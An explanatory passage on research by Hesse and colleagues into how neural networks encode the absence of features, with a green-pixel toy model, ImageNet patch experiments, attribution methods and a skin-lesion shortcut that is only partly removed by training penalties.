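Hesse and colleagues describe a simple way for a network to detect that a concept is absent. One neuron has a negative connection to another neuron that detects the concept, and something else keeps the first neuron active when the concept is missing. This can be another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant. The constant of 1.0 plays this role in the spam filter. It makes "not spam" the default class and keeps the score positive for an empty message, where only the absence of words could explain the decision.

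The definition has no minimum size for the effect and doesn't mention the class. A concept that lowers an activation by a tiny amount still counts, even if it could never change a prediction.

### The green-pixel network

To test the idea, Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Each image had 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels on a black background, and half also had one green pixel. The number of other pixels followed the same distribution in both classes, so only the green pixel was informative.

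The network had one output for "green pixel" and one for "no green pixel". Red and blue pixels kept the second output active through its positive connection to a channel that responded to those colors, and a green pixel suppressed it through its negative connection to a channel that responded to green. (A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.)

For an image without a green pixel, Integrated Gradients attributed the "no green pixel" output to the red and blue pixels. These pixels had raised the output, but they appeared in both classes. The reason for the decision was the absence of a green pixel, which the method could not score.

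This failure can occur without a default class. The network has no constants, so a black image makes both outputs 0 and is a neutral baseline. Yet a single red pixel is enough to put "no green pixel" ahead, so that pixel is a sufficient set. The explanation is non-empty, but a user would learn nothing about the colour green from it.

### Using inputs from other classes

Hesse and colleagues solve this with non-target attributions, which apply an attribution method to an image of one class to explain the score for another. Normally, a user explains the score for a class with an image of that class. When the researchers explained the "no green pixel" output with an image that contained a green pixel, that pixel got a negative attribution.

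The same approach works for message B. Its attributions for "not spam", measured from the empty message, are −0.8 for "winner" and +0.9 for "invoice", with nothing for "prize". Message A, which is spam, has attributions for "not spam" of −1.4 for "prize", −0.8 for "winner" and +0.5 for "meeting". "Prize" has the strongest negative effect, and comparing the two messages shows that B lacks it.

To explain a "no tumour" prediction for a brain scan, a user would compute attributions for that class on scans that do contain tumours. This avoids the problem that no region stands out, because those scans have a tumour to highlight. But these attributions explain how the model reacts to tumours in general, so the user still has to check that the original scan has nothing similar. They also don't show whether adding the missing feature would change the class. For example, a message with only "invoice"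 also lacks "prize", but adding "prize" would not be enough to make it spam.

Another technique, feature visualisation, usually looks for inputs that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. To find the concepts whose absence a neuron encodes, Hesse and colleagues minimise the activation instead:

x̂ = the input that minimises z(x)

Here z is the neuron's activation before the network replaces negative values with 0, because that step would hide the suppression. Of the 16 possible messages, the one with "prize" and "winner" gives the lowest score for "not spam", −1.2. In the green-pixel network, the patch with the lowest activation for "no green pixel" contained a green pixel.

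They recommend using these techniques alongside the standard ones. Attributions are noisy, so a negative value doesn't prove that a neuron encodes an absence. The definition is also hard to apply exactly to real images, because removing an object means putting something else in its place.

Hesse and colleagues also object to counterfactual images made by swapping patches. When they swapped the green pixel for a patch from the other class, the label changed, but this did not show whether the network relied on the presence of green, its absence or both. The edits by Kelly and colleagues are similarly ambiguous, because they add tumour-like values and overwrite healthy tissue at the same time.

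### Encoded absences in larger networks

To look for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took each channel or neuron in the last main layer and found the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image. The average activations were:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
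|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random ones, so an odd-looking corner alone does not explain the drop. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These high shares are less surprising because the researchers chose the patches for their low activation and the definition counts any drop.

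The effect on predictions was smaller. Hesse and colleagues pasted eight patches along the borders of images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The patches that least activated the most important channel changed 84% of predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that shows another breed of dog can also add evidence for that breed. When the patches could only suppress activations, 8.2% of predictions changed, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the 84% therefore probably came from evidence for other classes. They consider the 8.2% conservative because they chose patches for only one channel per image.

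Some channels seem to use absences to distinguish similar classes. One channel important for recognising border collies responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly, but they illustrate it with three channels and chose the clearest patches by hand.

Computing non-target attributions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take a long time. It is faster to find the least activating patches first and compute attributions only for the images they come from. For ResNet-50, this produced an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for random images.

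### A shortcut based on a missing patch

Encoded absences can also make a medical classifier unreliable. In a public collection of skin images, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this association by adding a patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

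A common remedy is to penalise the network during training when its score for the correct class depends on the patch. This discourages it from using the presence of a patch as evidence for "benign". But the network can still use the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant", so Hesse and colleagues added a penalty for the "malignant" score on benign images. The table shows the resulting accuracy:

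| Training | No patches (%) | Patches only on malignant images (%) | Malignant images with patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| penalty on the "benign" score | 77 | 41 | 17 |
| penalty on both scores | 81 | 59 | 43 |

The middle column gives the average accuracy for both kinds of lesion when the patches are on the malignant ones, the reverse of the training data. The last column gives the accuracy for the malignant lesions alone.

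With both penalties, the network matched the 81% accuracy of a network trained without patches. Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had removed the bias, but these test images had no patches either, so a network that still treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion could do well on them. The last column is a more direct test, and there the network still classified 57% of malignant lesions as benign. The second penalty made the network much less dependent on the patch and roughly doubled the computation, but a doctor who placed a coloured sticker next to a malignant lesion could still get the wrong answer.
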